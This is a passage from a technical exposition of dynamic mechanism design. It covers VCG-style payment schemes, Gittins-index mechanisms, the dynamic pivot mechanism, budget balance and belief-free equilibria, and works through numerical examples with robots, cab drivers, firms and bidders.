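
The companion paper gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Robot 1 earns 4 per period from its better action and 2 from its weaker one, while robot 2 earns 2 or 1. They cannot both take their better actions, and once robot 1 has taken its weaker action, it cannot return to the better one. The best policy gives robot 1 its better action, for a total of 5 per period. Each period, robot 2 has a 1% chance of losing the ability to take its weaker action, after which both robots earn 2 per period.

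Under this policy, robot 1 can expect to earn about 38 and robot 2 about 11. By the formula, robot 1 therefore pays 1.1 per period and robot 2 pays 3.8. (The paper's text assigns the two charges the other way round, which does not fit its own formula.)

Robot 2 can falsely report that it can no longer take its weaker action. The planner then makes both robots earn 2 forever.

| Robot 2's report | Its own reward | With payments | After the charge of 38 |
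|---|---|---|---|
| True | 11 | 49 | 11 |
| False | 20 | 40 | 2 |

Without payments, robot 2 would nearly double its earnings by lying. With them, it loses 9 by lying, with or without the charge.

#### When the charge exceeds the payments

Under Sequential-VCG, agents can expect to benefit at the start, but bad luck may later leave them worse off than if they had stayed out. Cavallo and colleagues show this with two agents. Agent 2 earns 0.4 every period. Agent 1 takes an action that leads, with equal probability, to a reward of 1 in every later period or to no reward. On average, agent 1 earns 0.5 per period, so agent 2 pays 0.5 per period.

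| | Agent 2's own reward | Payment | Charge | Agent 2's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome is known | 0.4 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.4 on average |
| Agent 1 is lucky | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 is unlucky | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If agent 1 is unlucky, agent 2 loses 0.1 in every period from then on. Agent 2 still does best by reporting honestly, but it would rather leave. The planner's budget also balances only on average, since the planner gains 0.5 per period if agent 1 is unlucky and loses 0.5 if agent 1 is lucky.

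If the charge were adjusted once the outcome is known, which may seem fairer, and agent 2's reports could affect what happens to agent 1, agent 2 might lie to steer agent 1 towards the state with no reward and so reduce its own charge.

The planner can safely recalculate the charge whenever it learns the joint state from a source other than the agents' reports. For example, if all the cabs start from the same depot every morning, the planner can set new charges each day, and drivers will be willing to sign up again whatever happened the day before. An inspector who checks robots' positions once a day would serve the same purpose. Bergemann and Välimäki's later payments keep agents willing to take part after every history.

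### When only one agent can act at a time

All these schemes require the planner to calculate an optimal policy, which is usually impractical because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Cavallo and colleagues study a special case where this is feasible. Each agent has a single project, the planner can run only one project per period, and projects that are not running do not change. An example is a server that runs one customer's program at a time.

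John Gittins showed in the 1970s that each project then has an index, which depends only on that project's model and current state, and that it is optimal always to run the project with the highest index. Ten projects with a hundred states each therefore need only 1,000 indices. The index is the highest average reward per period that the project can achieve before the planner stops it, with both rewards and periods discounted:

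G = max over stopping rules of E[Σ_t γ^t r_t] / E[Σ_t γ^t].

Suppose Finn now has a project that always pays 6. Eva's project is untested. It pays 1 the first time, and after that either 10 every time or 1 every time, with equal probability. Only Eva sees which of the two it is. The discount factor is again 0.9.

The best stopping rule for Eva's project is to run it once and continue only if it turns out well. Under this rule, the expected discounted reward is 1 + 0.5 × 90 = 46 and the expected discounted number of periods is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The index is 46/5.5, or about 8.4, which is more than Finn's 6. The planner should therefore try Eva's project first, even though it yields less today and would average only 5.5 per period afterwards. Trying it gives an expected total of 73, compared with 60 for always running Finn's.

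If Eva's project turns out badly, she would like to hide this, because she earns 1 per period if the planner keeps running it and nothing otherwise. With Groves payments, she receives 6 per period if she tells the truth, because Finn then earns 6.

#### Estimating the charges by simulation

The indices are enough to choose which project to run, but to set the charges, the planner also needs to know what the agents will earn in total. In the Sequential-Gittins-VCG mechanism, the planner estimates this total by simulating the optimal policy from the starting state, alongside the real run. Each agent's charge in a period depends on the rewards in the simulations for that period. One simulation is enough for the charges to be right on average, and using more makes them less variable.

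The printed formula charges each agent for all the simulated rewards, including its own, which would reduce every agent's expected payoff to zero. The theorem that each agent keeps its own reward on average holds only if the charge leaves out that agent's own simulated reward.

In Distributed-Gittins-VCG, the agents do most of the calculation. Each computes the indices for its own project and reports them along with its current state. An agent could influence its own charge if the simulations used its reported indices, so the planner runs separate simulations without i for each agent i and charges i what the others earn in them.

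These charges are higher, because the others can do at least as well when the planner serves only them. In the example, Finn would earn 60 without Eva, and Eva would earn 50.5 without Finn. The table gives expected payoffs under the three schemes.

| Scheme | Eva | Finn | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential-Groves | 73 | 73 | −73 |
| Sequential-Gittins-VCG | 46 | 27 | 0 |
| Distributed-Gittins-VCG | 13 | 22.5 | 37.5 |

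Letting the agents do the calculations leaves them with less than half of the total, and the planner keeps the rest. Each agent receives what its presence adds to the total. For example, the total is 60 without Eva and 73 with her, so she receives 13.

#### Asking agents for their initial beliefs

The last mechanism also doesn't require the planner to know the models. It applies to a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and must balance trying new machines against playing those that have paid well. In Cavallo and colleagues' version, each machine, or arm, belongs to a different agent, who receives its payouts and is the only one who sees them. Every agent wants the planner to always play its arm.

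An arm's local state is what its owner has learned about it. Suppose the owner has seen three plays, one of which paid, and estimates the chance of a payout as the share of plays that paid. The estimate is now 1/3, and it will rise to 1/2 if the next play pays or fall to 1/4 if it doesn't. These probabilities define a Markov chain, so the Gittins index applies, and playing the arm with the highest index is the best way to learn.

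Under the Learning-Gittins-VCG mechanism, agents first report their prior beliefs, for example as a list of imaginary results such as 01011. In each period, they report their current states and indices, and the planner plays the arm with the highest reported index. An arm has infinitely many states, so agents cannot list all their indices in advance, and the planner asks for them as needed, both for the real arms and for those in the simulations. Agents can ignore states in the distant future when computing an index, because at a discount factor of 0.9 a payout 50 periods away is worth only about half a percent of its face value.

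Honest reporting is again a Markov perfect equilibrium, but agents are indifferent about part of what they report. The planner chooses arms using only the reported indices, so an agent who reports the right index loses nothing by misreporting its prior or its state. Cavallo and colleagues suggest randomly checking whether the reported state and index match, and fining the agent if they do not.

The indices an agent reports for the simulations also do not affect its own payoff, since they determine only what other agents pay. False indices would not make anyone worse off on average, but they could lower the charges and leave the planner with a deficit.

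The charges are also only as accurate as the initial beliefs, because updating the charges with agents' later reports could give agents new reasons to lie. Cavallo and colleagues concede that if the agents know little about their arms at the start, a charge may be little better than a random guess at what the planner would charge if it could use all the later reports.

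## What the guarantee costs and where it fails

Sequential-VCG fixes each agent's charge in advance, so an agent may later regret joining. The dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki avoids this problem.

### Keeping agents willing to take part

Let W(s) be the highest expected total reward that the planner can achieve from the joint state s, and W_−i(s) the highest total for the others if agent i did not exist. Agent i's marginal contribution is

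M_i(s) = W(s) − W_−i(s).

The dynamic pivot mechanism gives agent i an expected payoff of exactly M_i(s) from every state onwards. To do so, it gives the agent m_i(s) = M_i(s) − γ E[M_i(s′)] in each period, where s′ is the next state. An agent whose own reward is r_i therefore pays r_i − m_i(s), which works out as

p_i(s) = Σ_j≠i [r_j(s_j, a_j^−i) − r_j(s_j, a_j)] + γ [W_−i(after a^−i) − W_−i(after a)].

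Here a is the planner's joint action and a^−i is what it would do without agent i. The sum is what the others lose today because of agent i, and the last term is what they lose later.

Suppose Eva's job is worth 5, Finn's is worth 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without Eva, Finn would get 3 today. With her there, his job waits until tomorrow, so it is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 now. Eva therefore pays 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 and keeps 4.7. Finn delays nobody, so he pays nothing and keeps 2.7. The amounts they keep equal their marginal contributions, because the total is 7.7 with both of them, 3 without Eva and 5 without Finn.

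For any number of jobs in order of value, v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ …, the owner of job i pays

(1 − γ)(v_i+1 + γ v_i+2 + γ² v_i+3 + …)

when the machine does that job. With a third job worth 2, Eva would pay 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.48 and Finn would pay 0.2. If the machine could only ever do one job, Eva would have to pay the full 3.

Honesty is optimal for much the same reason as under Groves payments. If agent i's report leads to some action a′, its payoff after the payment is the total reward of all agents under a′, now and later, minus W_−i(s). The agent cannot influence W_−i(s), and the planner already chooses the action that maximizes the total. Agents are also willing to stay, because M_i(s) is never negative as long as the planner can serve the others as before without harming agent i. In the earlier example, the unlucky agent that lost 0.1 per period under Sequential-VCG has no effect on the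 other agent, so here it pays nothing and keeps its 0.4.

The guarantee is again periodic ex post incentive compatibility, so later news can still cause regret. In the earlier example where Eva's job turns out to be worth either 8 or 0, she pays 0.3 to go first and gets nothing for it if the job is worth 0.

Bergemann and Välimäki also apply their payments to an object that goes to one bidder per period while bidders learn what it is worth to them. The winner pays (1 − γ)W_−i and the others pay nothing. The same rule applies to the two projects from the previous section, where Finn's always yields 6 and Eva's yields 1 the first time and then either 10 or 1 forever. Eva pays 6 whenever her project runs, so she loses 5 in the trial period. After that, she gains 4 per period if the trial went well and stops paying if it went badly. Her expected payoff is −5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 13.

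With three or more bidders, the price can exceed what any rival would get from the object. If Gus had a project that always paid 9, the planner would always run it, and Gus would pay 0.1 × 73 = 7.3 per period. That is more than Finn's project yields alone (6) or Eva's averages alone (about 5), because without Gus the planner could try Eva's and fall back on Finn's.

Other payment schedules would give the same incentives. For example, Eva could pay 0.33 one period later instead of 0.3 now. Bergemann and Välimäki exclude such delays with a condition called efficient exit, under which an agent that can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. They prove that, under this condition and with a diverse enough range of possible preferences, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that keeps agents honest and willing to stay after every history.

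The proof considers agents who want something only once. Suppose a passer-by wants the machine for this period only, and Finn would lose 0.3 if his job were delayed to make room. At a price of 0.2, a passer-by who values the slot at 0.25 would take it, although Finn would lose more than the slot is worth to the passer-by. At a price of 0.4, a passer-by who values the slot at 0.35 would leave rather than pay, although he should get it because he values it more than Finn would lose.

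### Balancing the budget

Agents' payments leave the planner with a surplus when they compete for a machine, but the planner usually runs a deficit when agents need one another. Suppose a seller can make something for 4 that a buyer values at 10. The trade creates a gain of 6 and requires both of them, so each has a marginal contribution of 6. The buyer pays 4, the seller receives 10, and the planner must cover the remaining 6.

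*On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism* (Yoon, 2015) covers such deficits with a fee that agents pay at the start. An agent will pay at most what it expects to gain from taking part, which can be nothing in a one-off trade. Suppose the buyer's value is 10 or 0 and the seller's cost is 4 or 12, each with probability 1/2 and independently in each period. They trade a quarter of the time, so the surplus and the deficit both average 1.5 per period. If there is only one period, a buyer with a value of 0 gains nothing, and neither does a seller with a cost of 12.

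If the buyer and the seller trade forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected deficit has a present value of 15. Even if both start in their worst states, each expects to gain 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 from later periods, so each will pay a fee of 7.5, and the two fees cover the deficit. In this example, fees can balance the budget if the discount factor is at least 1/2.

Yoon proves that this works if agents are patient enough, there are finitely many states, actions do not affect how states change, and the states keep mixing, so that the effect of the starting state fades. It fails if agents may start in a state where they will never want anything, because they would refuse to pay a fee. Bergemann and Välimäki's uniqueness proof assumes that such states exist.

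#### A buyer and a seller who trade twice

Yoon's fees balance the budget only on average over the whole game. Athey and Segal balance it exactly by having the agents pay one another. They illustrate the difficulty with a seller and a buyer who trade in two periods. Producing x units in a period costs the seller cx²/2, where c is between 1 and 2 and only the seller knows it. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer in the first period and v in the second, where v is between 0 and 1 and the buyer learns it privately between the periods. The efficient quantities are 1/c and v/c. The numbers below are calculated assuming that all values of c and v are equally likely and that nobody discounts.

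If the buyer reports v̂, the seller has to produce v̂/c units at a cost of v̂²/(2c). Charging the buyer this cost would make honesty optimal, but the planner has to decide which c to use.

One option is to base the payment on the prior beliefs, under which 1/c averages 0.693, so the buyer would pay 0.693 × v̂²/2. This works in a one-off trade, where the buyer does not know c. But here the buyer can work out c from the quantity traded in the first period, which was 1/c. If c is 1.8, the buyer's gain is v v̂/1.8 − 0.347v̂², which is highest at v̂ = 0.8v, so the buyer understates v by a fifth.

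Another option is to charge the buyer v̂²/(2ĉ), where ĉ is the seller's reported cost. The buyer then reports honestly, but the charge goes to the seller, who can raise it by reporting a lower cost. The seller also receives the buyer's expected benefit from both trades, which is (1 + 1/3)/ĉ because v² averages 1/3. That payment alone would make the seller honest, but with the buyer's charge added, a seller whose c is 1.8 does best by reporting 1.6.

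Athey and Segal's solution is to make each agent pay only for the change in the expected externality that its own report causes. Before the buyer reports, the expected cost of the second trade is (1/3)/(2ĉ). The buyer therefore pays

(v̂² − 1/3)/(2ĉ).

The subtracted part does not depend on v̂, so the buyer still reports honestly. The whole payment averages zero for every ĉ, so the seller cannot expect to gain from it by lying about costs. Similarly, the seller receives (4/3)(1/ĉ − 0.693) from the buyer, which is how much the seller's report changes the buyer's expected benefit. Both payments are transfers between the buyer and the seller, so they add no money and remove none.

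Athey and Segal call the general version the balanced team mechanism. It is only Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that an agent does best by being honest on average over what it does not know. If the seller knew in advance that v would be 1, the payments would no longer average out, and a seller whose c is 1.5 would do best to claim 1.8. Their team mechanism, which pays each agent what all the others earn, keeps the periodic ex post property but needs money from outside.

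#### When the planner wants revenue

The planner may want to maximize revenue instead of total reward. *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual Pivot Mechanism* (Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh, 2011) shows how to do this when each buyer's value is the product or sum of something the buyer knows at the start and something the buyer learns later. For example, an online retailer buying advertisements knows its profit per sale but has to learn how often an advertisement leads to a sale.

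The Virtual-Pivot mechanism uses the buyer's first report to set a permanent weight, then runs a dynamic pivot mechanism on the weighted values. If initial profits s are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the value is s times the chance of a sale, the weight is 2 − 1/s. A retailer with s = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.75, one with s = 0.6 gets 1/3, and those below 0.5 get nothing. The retailer with s = 0.6 wins the advertising space only if its chance of a sale is three times as high as the other's, although giving it the space would be efficient at a ratio of 4/3.

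Raising the extra revenue reduces efficiency, but honesty remains periodic ex post incentive compatible. Kakade and colleagues let buyers report all their past information again in every period, so that a buyer who has lied can go back to reporting truthfully.

### Rewards that depend on the others' states

All these schemes assume private values. *Efficient Dynamic Mechanisms in Environments with Interdependent Valuations* (Liu, 2014) gives an example where this assumption fails. Two firms want a licence to drill for oil, and only firm 1 knows how much oil there is.

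| Amount of oil | Profit if firm 1 drills | Profit if firm 2 drills |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 |

Firm 1 should drill if the amount is 4, and firm 2 should drill if it is 6. Under Groves payments, firm 1 would always report 6, because the 12 it would receive is more than it can earn by drilling.

No other payment works either. Let T be the extra payment firm 1 gets for reporting 6 and giving up the licence. If the amount is 4, firm 1 is honest only if T is at most 7. If the amount is 6, firm 1 is honest only if T is at least 11.

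The problem is that an extra unit of oil is worth 2 to firm 1 and 3 to firm 2, so firm 1 should give up the licence when it most wants to keep it. If firm 2's profits were 8 and 10 instead, firm 1 should drill only if the amount is 6, and charging it 9 for the licence would achieve this. Liu extends this solution to games with many periods, but it requires each agent's information to be a single number, and a rise in that number must favour the same actions for the agent as for the group. Liu notes that earlier work found that efficient mechanisms generally do not exist when agents' information is independent and has several dimensions.

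A planner can also wait for evidence, as in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024), where payments depend on a later estimate of the unknown fact. Suppose the planner gets an estimate of the amount of oil after the drilling, and the estimate is right on average. If firm 2 received the licence, the planner pays firm 1 three times the estimate minus 6. Firm 1 then expects 6 for giving up the licence if the amount is 4 and 12 if it is 6, so it is honest. The estimate can be noisy because firm 2's profit is linear in the amount of oil, so errors in the payment average out.

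In Claudio Mezzetti's version, agents report the rewards they actually received. Firm 2 would report its profit, and firm 1's payment would depend on that report. Liu objects that agents have no reason to report their rewards correctly, since their own payoff no longer depends on what they say.

Liu's own solution uses the other agents' later reports. Suppose there is a second licence for a neighbouring area. Only firm 2 knows how much oil is there, and the two areas have the same amount with probability 3/4. If firm 1 gives up the first licence, it later receives 4 if firm 2 reports 4 for the second area, and 16 if firm 2 reports 6.

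- If the first area has 4 units, firm 1 expects 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 7 for giving up the licence, the same as it would earn by drilling.
- If it has 6 units, firm 1 expects 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 16 = 13, more than the 11 from drilling.

Firm 2's report affects only firm 1's payment here, so it does not change firm 2's incentives. Liu proves that such payments can make truthful reporting periodic ex post incentive compatible in infinite-horizon games with finitely many states. The main condition is that each agent's current state helps predict the others' next states in a sufficiently distinctive way. Cavallo and colleagues' independent chains do not meet this condition.

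### Correlated local states

Liu's payments require correlation, but correlation undermines some of the other payments. Suppose Finn has heard that Eva's customer will cancel tomorrow, which would make her job worthless if it has to wait. Her job is worth 5 today, while Finn's is worth 3 today and nothing tomorrow. Values are still private, but Finn's information now helps to predict Eva's next state.

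The planner should do Eva's job first. If Finn hides what he knows, the planner expects her job to keep its value and does his first, for an apparent total of 3 + 4.5 = 7.5. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges him for Eva's apparent loss from the delay, which is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. He gains 2.5 by lying, because his report affects the planner's estimate of the harm he does.

Under Groves payments, Finn receives 5 if he is honest. If he lies, he earns 3 and receives nothing the next day, because Eva then reports that her job is worthless. Sequential-Groves and Athey and Segal's team mechanism therefore still work under correlation, since they pay agents according to what the others report at the time. The balanced team mechanism needs independence because its payments must average zero whatever the other agents know. Yoon does not assume independence, but when actions cannot affect how states change,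 the dynamic pivot mechanism reduces to an ordinary VCG mechanism in each period, with no future harm to estimate.

A planner might also try to use correlation between reports in the same period, as Crémer and McLean did for one-off decisions. Liu shows that this can fail when agents know something in advance about the correlation. In a variant of the oil example, firm 1 first learns privately whether the two firms' signals will tend to agree or disagree. It can lie about this and then about the oil. If the area has 6 units, it wins the licence for an average price of 7 and makes a profit of 4, whereas it would have made nothing by reporting honestly.

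### When the planner's model is wrong

An agent may also lie to correct a planner who has the wrong model. If the planner's estimate of each option's value to an agent is off by at most ε, and the planner chooses the option with the highest estimated total, the agent can gain at most 2ε by lying. The option the planner would have chosen may be worth up to ε less to the agent than estimated, and the option the agent steers the planner to may be worth up to ε more.

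*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this kind of argument for one-off decisions in which the planner learns preferences from the agents' feedback. The bound holds even if the other agents' feedback is false. Over many periods, errors add up. If the planner's predictions of the total reward are off by up to ε in every period, an agent could gain as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

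#### Learning the payments

A planner that starts without a model can learn one, but pivot payments make the learning unusually slow. To calculate W_−i, the planner has to know how well it could serve the other agents without agent i. It never carries out the policy that would do this best, and ordinary learning algorithms mostly explore policies that look good for the whole group.

The algorithm in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) therefore begins by exploring widely without regard to rewards. After T rounds, its regret, the total shortfall compared with a planner who knew the model from the start, is of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The paper proves that no algorithm can achieve a lower order. The average shortfall per round thus falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared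 with four times as many in ordinary reinforcement learning, where regret is typically of order T^(1/2). The average gain from lying also approaches zero. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) treats the case where the planner cannot explore and has to rely on data collected beforehand.

In Lyu and colleagues' model, the game returns to its starting state after every round. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, study auctions in a market that never resets. Their algorithm works in episodes of increasing length:

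1. The seller switches to a new allocation policy and charges nothing until the market has settled into its new long-run pattern.
2. It then charges the current prices and records the bidders' reports. The policy gives every possible allocation some minimum probability, so that the seller keeps learning about all of them.
3. At the end of the episode, it recalculates the policy and the prices, including what the best policy would be without each bidder.

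Regret is of order εT + T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the loss per round from continued exploration. The seller can make ε as small as it likes, but less exploration means longer episodes. In the long run, a bidder gains nothing on average by lying if the other bidders' reports follow a fixed pattern.

Leon and Etesami assume that the market can move from any state to any other in a single round, whatever the seller does. This excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot losing the ability to take an action. More importantly, the seller in both models sees the state, and only the bidders' rewards are private. These error bounds therefore do not apply to a dispatcher who has to ask the drivers where they are.

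### Agents that the planner cannot always reach

The dispatcher may also lose contact with a cab. *Partially-Synchronized DEC-MDPs in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Seuken, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) considers cabs that drive through tunnels or have faulty radios. Drivers also choose their own routes, which the dispatcher cannot observe.

While a driver is in contact, the dispatcher gives them an emergency policy, which says what to do in each local state if contact is lost. Every driver earns a payment equal to what the dispatcher expects the others to earn, given everyone's latest reports and instructions. A driver who is out of contact receives the missed payments on returning, with interest to make up for discounting. If a driver misses two payments of 5 at a discount factor of 0.9, the amount due in the next period, including that period's own payment of 5, is 5/0.81 + 5/0.9 + 5 = 16.7.

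Seuken and colleagues prove that reporting honestly and following instructions is an equilibrium, whatever a driver believes about the dispatcher's information. The proof assumes that a driver never knows more about the other cabs than the dispatcher does. A driver who saw a missing cab broken down by the road could have a reason to lie to correct the dispatcher's plan. The proof also requires that drivers who owe money can't avoid paying by staying out of contact forever.

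The scheme fails if one agent's hidden action affects another's reward. Suppose agent 2 can choose between two actions. The first earns 1 for agent 2 and 10 for agent 1, while the second earns 2 for agent 2 and nothing for agent 1. The planner asks for the first action and pays agent 2 the 10 that agent 1 is expected to earn. Agent 2 can secretly take the second action and collect 12 instead of 11, because its payment depends on what the planner expects agent 1 to earn and not on what agent 1 receives.

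Losing contact also makes the planner's own problem harder. Seuken and colleagues show that the planner can find the best policy in polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed and there is a known limit on how long each can be out of contact. If the game never ends and there is no such limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves a given total reward.

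## Equilibria that need no beliefs and no payments

Without a planner to pay them, players can reward and punish one another only through their later actions. In some games, these rewards and punishments are enough to make beliefs irrelevant. Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, study two-player repeated games in which chance picks a state at the start and each player learns only part of it. They call an equilibrium belief-free if, for every possible state, the players' strategies would still form a subgame perfect equilibrium with that state known to both players.

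### A prisoner's dilemma with two possible states

In one of Hörner and Lovo's examples, only player 1 knows the state. Both players see all actions, but not the payoffs they produce. Here are the payoffs with simple numbers, listing player 1's first.

| State | Both play T | 1 plays T, 2 plays B | 1 plays B, 2 plays T | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

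In state 1, T means cooperating and B means defecting. In state 2, the meanings are reversed. In either state, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's payoff by 2. If they played only once, player 2 would want to play B in state 1 and T in state 2, so the best action would depend on player 2's belief about the state.

In the repeated game, the following strategies form a belief-free equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2.

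- Player 1 cooperates, which means playing T in state 1 and B in state 2.
- Player 2 starts with T and then copies player 1's previous action.
- If player 2 plays anything else, player 1 defects in the next period as a penalty. Player 2 ignores player 1's action in a penalty period and goes on copying the last action before it.

In an ordinary period, cooperating lowers player 1's payoff by 1 but leads player 2 to cooperate in the next period, which is worth 2γ to player 1. At γ = 0.9, this is 1.8, so cooperating is better. In a penalty period, player 2 will ignore what player 1 does, so player 1 does best to defect.

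The action player 2 would copy means either cooperating or defecting, depending on the true state. If it means cooperating, copying lowers player 2's payoff by 1 but avoids a penalty of 2γ. If it means defecting, copying raises the payoff by 1 and also avoids the penalty. Player 2 should therefore copy in both states, even if player 2 somehow knows that the state is 1 and that player 1 played B by mistake.

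At γ = 0.9, each player earns 10 in state 1. In state 2, player 2's first action is a defection, so player 1 earns 8 and player 2 earns 11. Player 2 learns the state from player 1's first action but never needs to know it. Hörner and Lovo point out that belief-free equilibria also remain equilibria if players observe signals of their payoffs and learn from them. This was not true of the two radio senders' plans, because a sender who saw its packets collide had a reason to change its plan.

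### When the hidden fact is what the other player has seen

Players may also know all the payoffs but not what the others have observed. An example is a market in which firms offer secret discounts, so that each can only guess from its own sales whether a rival has cut prices. Economists call this private monitoring. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, define an equilibrium of such a game as belief-free if, after every pair of private histories h_i and h_j and for every alternative plan σ_i′,

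U_i(σ_i after h_i, σ_j after h_j) ≥ U_i(σ_i′, σ_j after h_j).

The player's plan is therefore optimal even if the player finds out exactly what the other has seen.

Suppose Ida and Jon can help each other every week. As before, helping costs 1 and gives the other person 2 on average. Neither sees whether the other has helped, but each gets a private signal that is right 90% of the time. The errors in their signals are independent, and the discount factor is 0.9. Both help in the first week. From then on, each always helps after a good signal and helps with probability 0.306 after a bad one.

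If Ida helps, the chance that Jon gets a good signal rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance that he helps her next week then rises by 0.8 × 0.694 = 0.556, which is worth 0.9 × 0.556 × 2 = 1 to her today. Helping also lowers her payoff today by 1, so she is indifferent between helping and not helping every week, whatever Jon has seen so far. Her total payoff is 8.75 whether she always helps or never helps, compared with 0 if neither of them ever helped.

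Some indifference is hard to avoid here. Suppose Ida were certain to help and Jon got a bad signal. He would know that it was a false alarm and that Ida was unaware of it. He would learn nothing from it about what she will do next, so he would be willing to punish her for it only if he were indifferent between punishing and not punishing. But if he never punished her, she would have no reason to help.

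### How beliefs drop out

As with Groves payments, a player's beliefs are irrelevant if the prescribed action is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the hidden facts are. Let D(ω) be its advantage over some alternative when the hidden facts are ω. This advantage can be zero or positive throughout for different reasons:

- Indifference makes D(ω) zero for every ω, at least when the player compares the actions that the strategy might use. Ida's choice between helping and not helping is an example.
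- Ex post optimality makes D(ω) zero or positive for every ω, so one plan is best in each possible state. In the first period of the two-state game, player 2's advantage from playing T is 0.8 in state 1 and 2.8 in state 2. Any average of these is positive.
- Groves payments achieve the same by aligning each agent's interests with the group's.

Payments lead to the best total for the group and do not require patience. Without them, incentives come from future behaviour, so players who care too little about the future will not cooperate. There may also be many belief-free equilibria, some of them bad. For example, Ida and Jon never helping each other is also a belief-free equilibrium.

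### Where they depend on history

A belief-free equilibrium satisfies the Markov clause if players can repeat actions that are best replies in every state. Ely and colleagues note that any sequence of one-shot equilibria that ignores history is belief-free. This includes the case where Ida and Jon never help.

The two-state game has no belief-free equilibrium in strategies that depend only on a player's own state. Player 2 has no private information, so under such a strategy player 2 could not react to anything player 1 does. If player 1 did not react to past actions either, player 2 would have to defect, which means playing B in state 1 and T in state 2, and player 2 cannot do both while ignoring history. Cooperation requires player 2 to respond to player 1's past actions, even though those actions no longer affect any payoff.

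Ida and Jon similarly depend on history, since each responds to last week's signal. Ely and colleagues call such a strategy "Markovian", but its state is the payoff the player is currently willing to let the other player have. They prove that two such states are enough. In the first, the player gives the other player the highest belief-free equilibrium payoff, and in the second, the lowest. The player switches between the states at random, with probabilities that depend on the signals received. These states are part of the player's memory and would not appear in Maskin and Tirole's coarsest grouping of histories.

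In Hörner and Lovo's model, states also never change, whereas a cab's state changes as it moves. Hörner and Lovo leave changing states to further research and suggest studying firms whose costs vary from period to period.

### When belief-free equilibria exist

In games with a hidden state, Hörner and Lovo show that equilibrium payoffs must be incentive compatible and individually rational. Incentive compatibility means that no player can gain by acting as if their information were different. Individual rationality means that players get at least as much as they can secure for themselves. If only player 1 knows the state, this minimum must hold for player 2 in each state, because player 2 might be certain of any of them. Player 1's payoffs must satisfy a joint condition across states, because player 2 has to punish without knowing the state. For any weights on the states, the weighted average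 of player 1's payoffs must be at least the value of a one-shot game whose payoffs are averaged with the same weights.

Conversely, if some payoffs pass both tests and would still pass them after any small change, sufficiently patient players can achieve those payoffs in a belief-free equilibrium. In Hörner and Lovo's construction, players repeatedly report their information through their actions. A player who thinks the other's last report was false expects a true one soon, so going along with the false report for now is better than facing a long punishment.

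Some games have no payoffs that pass. In this example, only player 1 knows the state.

| State | 1 plays U, 2 plays L | 1 plays U, 2 plays R | 1 plays D, 2 plays L | 1 plays D, 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, −4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 10, −4 |

1. Player 2 can secure more than 0 in either state. The outcome that gives player 2 −4 can therefore occur at most a fifth of the time, since no other outcome gives player 2 more than 1.
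2. Player 1 then earns at most 10/5 + 4/5 = 2.8 per period in each state.
3. Player 1 could instead choose U and D at random with equal probability, whatever the state. If player 2 plays L a fraction q of the time, this earns 0.5 + 5q in state 1 and 5.5 − 5q in state 2.
4. These amounts add up to 6, so player 1 earns at least 3 in one of the states. This is more than 2.8, so player 1 would deviate there.

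Player 1 gains by hiding the state, but player 2 must do as well as if the state were known. If player 2 knows their own payoffs, this conflict does not arise, and some payoffs always pass the tests.

Another sufficient condition is that the players can share the gains in a way that does not depend on the state, and can punish each other without knowing the state. Suppose two firms' costs are between 2 and 5, and buyers will pay up to 8. The firms can split the market at a price of 8 whatever their costs are, and either can punish the other by cutting its price below 2. Hörner and Lovo say that most kinds of auction also meet the condition if bidders can bid as low and as high as the possible values.

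When both players have private information, an equilibrium that needs no beliefs may not exist, even if each player knows their own payoffs. In another example, each player may be ordinary or stubborn. When two ordinary players meet, one outcome gives them 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 3, and the rest give them nothing. A stubborn player almost always insists on the action that leads to their favourite outcome, and an ordinary opponent has to accept it about three quarters of the time. An ordinary player can therefore get about 2.25 by pretending to be stubborn. In equilibrium, two ordinary players must each get at least this much, or about 4.5 in total, but their payoffs never add up to more than 4, so no such equilibrium exists.

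*Belief-free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Lovo and Tomala, 2009) extends the analysis to any number of players. The players may now be unable to tell who has deviated, so payoffs must also satisfy "joint rationality". If players know their own payoffs, pairs of states that at least three players can tell apart cause no difficulty. For the remaining pairs, an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist for all payoffs only if, among other conditions, each state has a player who is as well informed as all the others. Drivers who know only their own positions would fail this condition even if their cabs never moved, so the existence of a belief-free equilibrium would depend on their payoffs.

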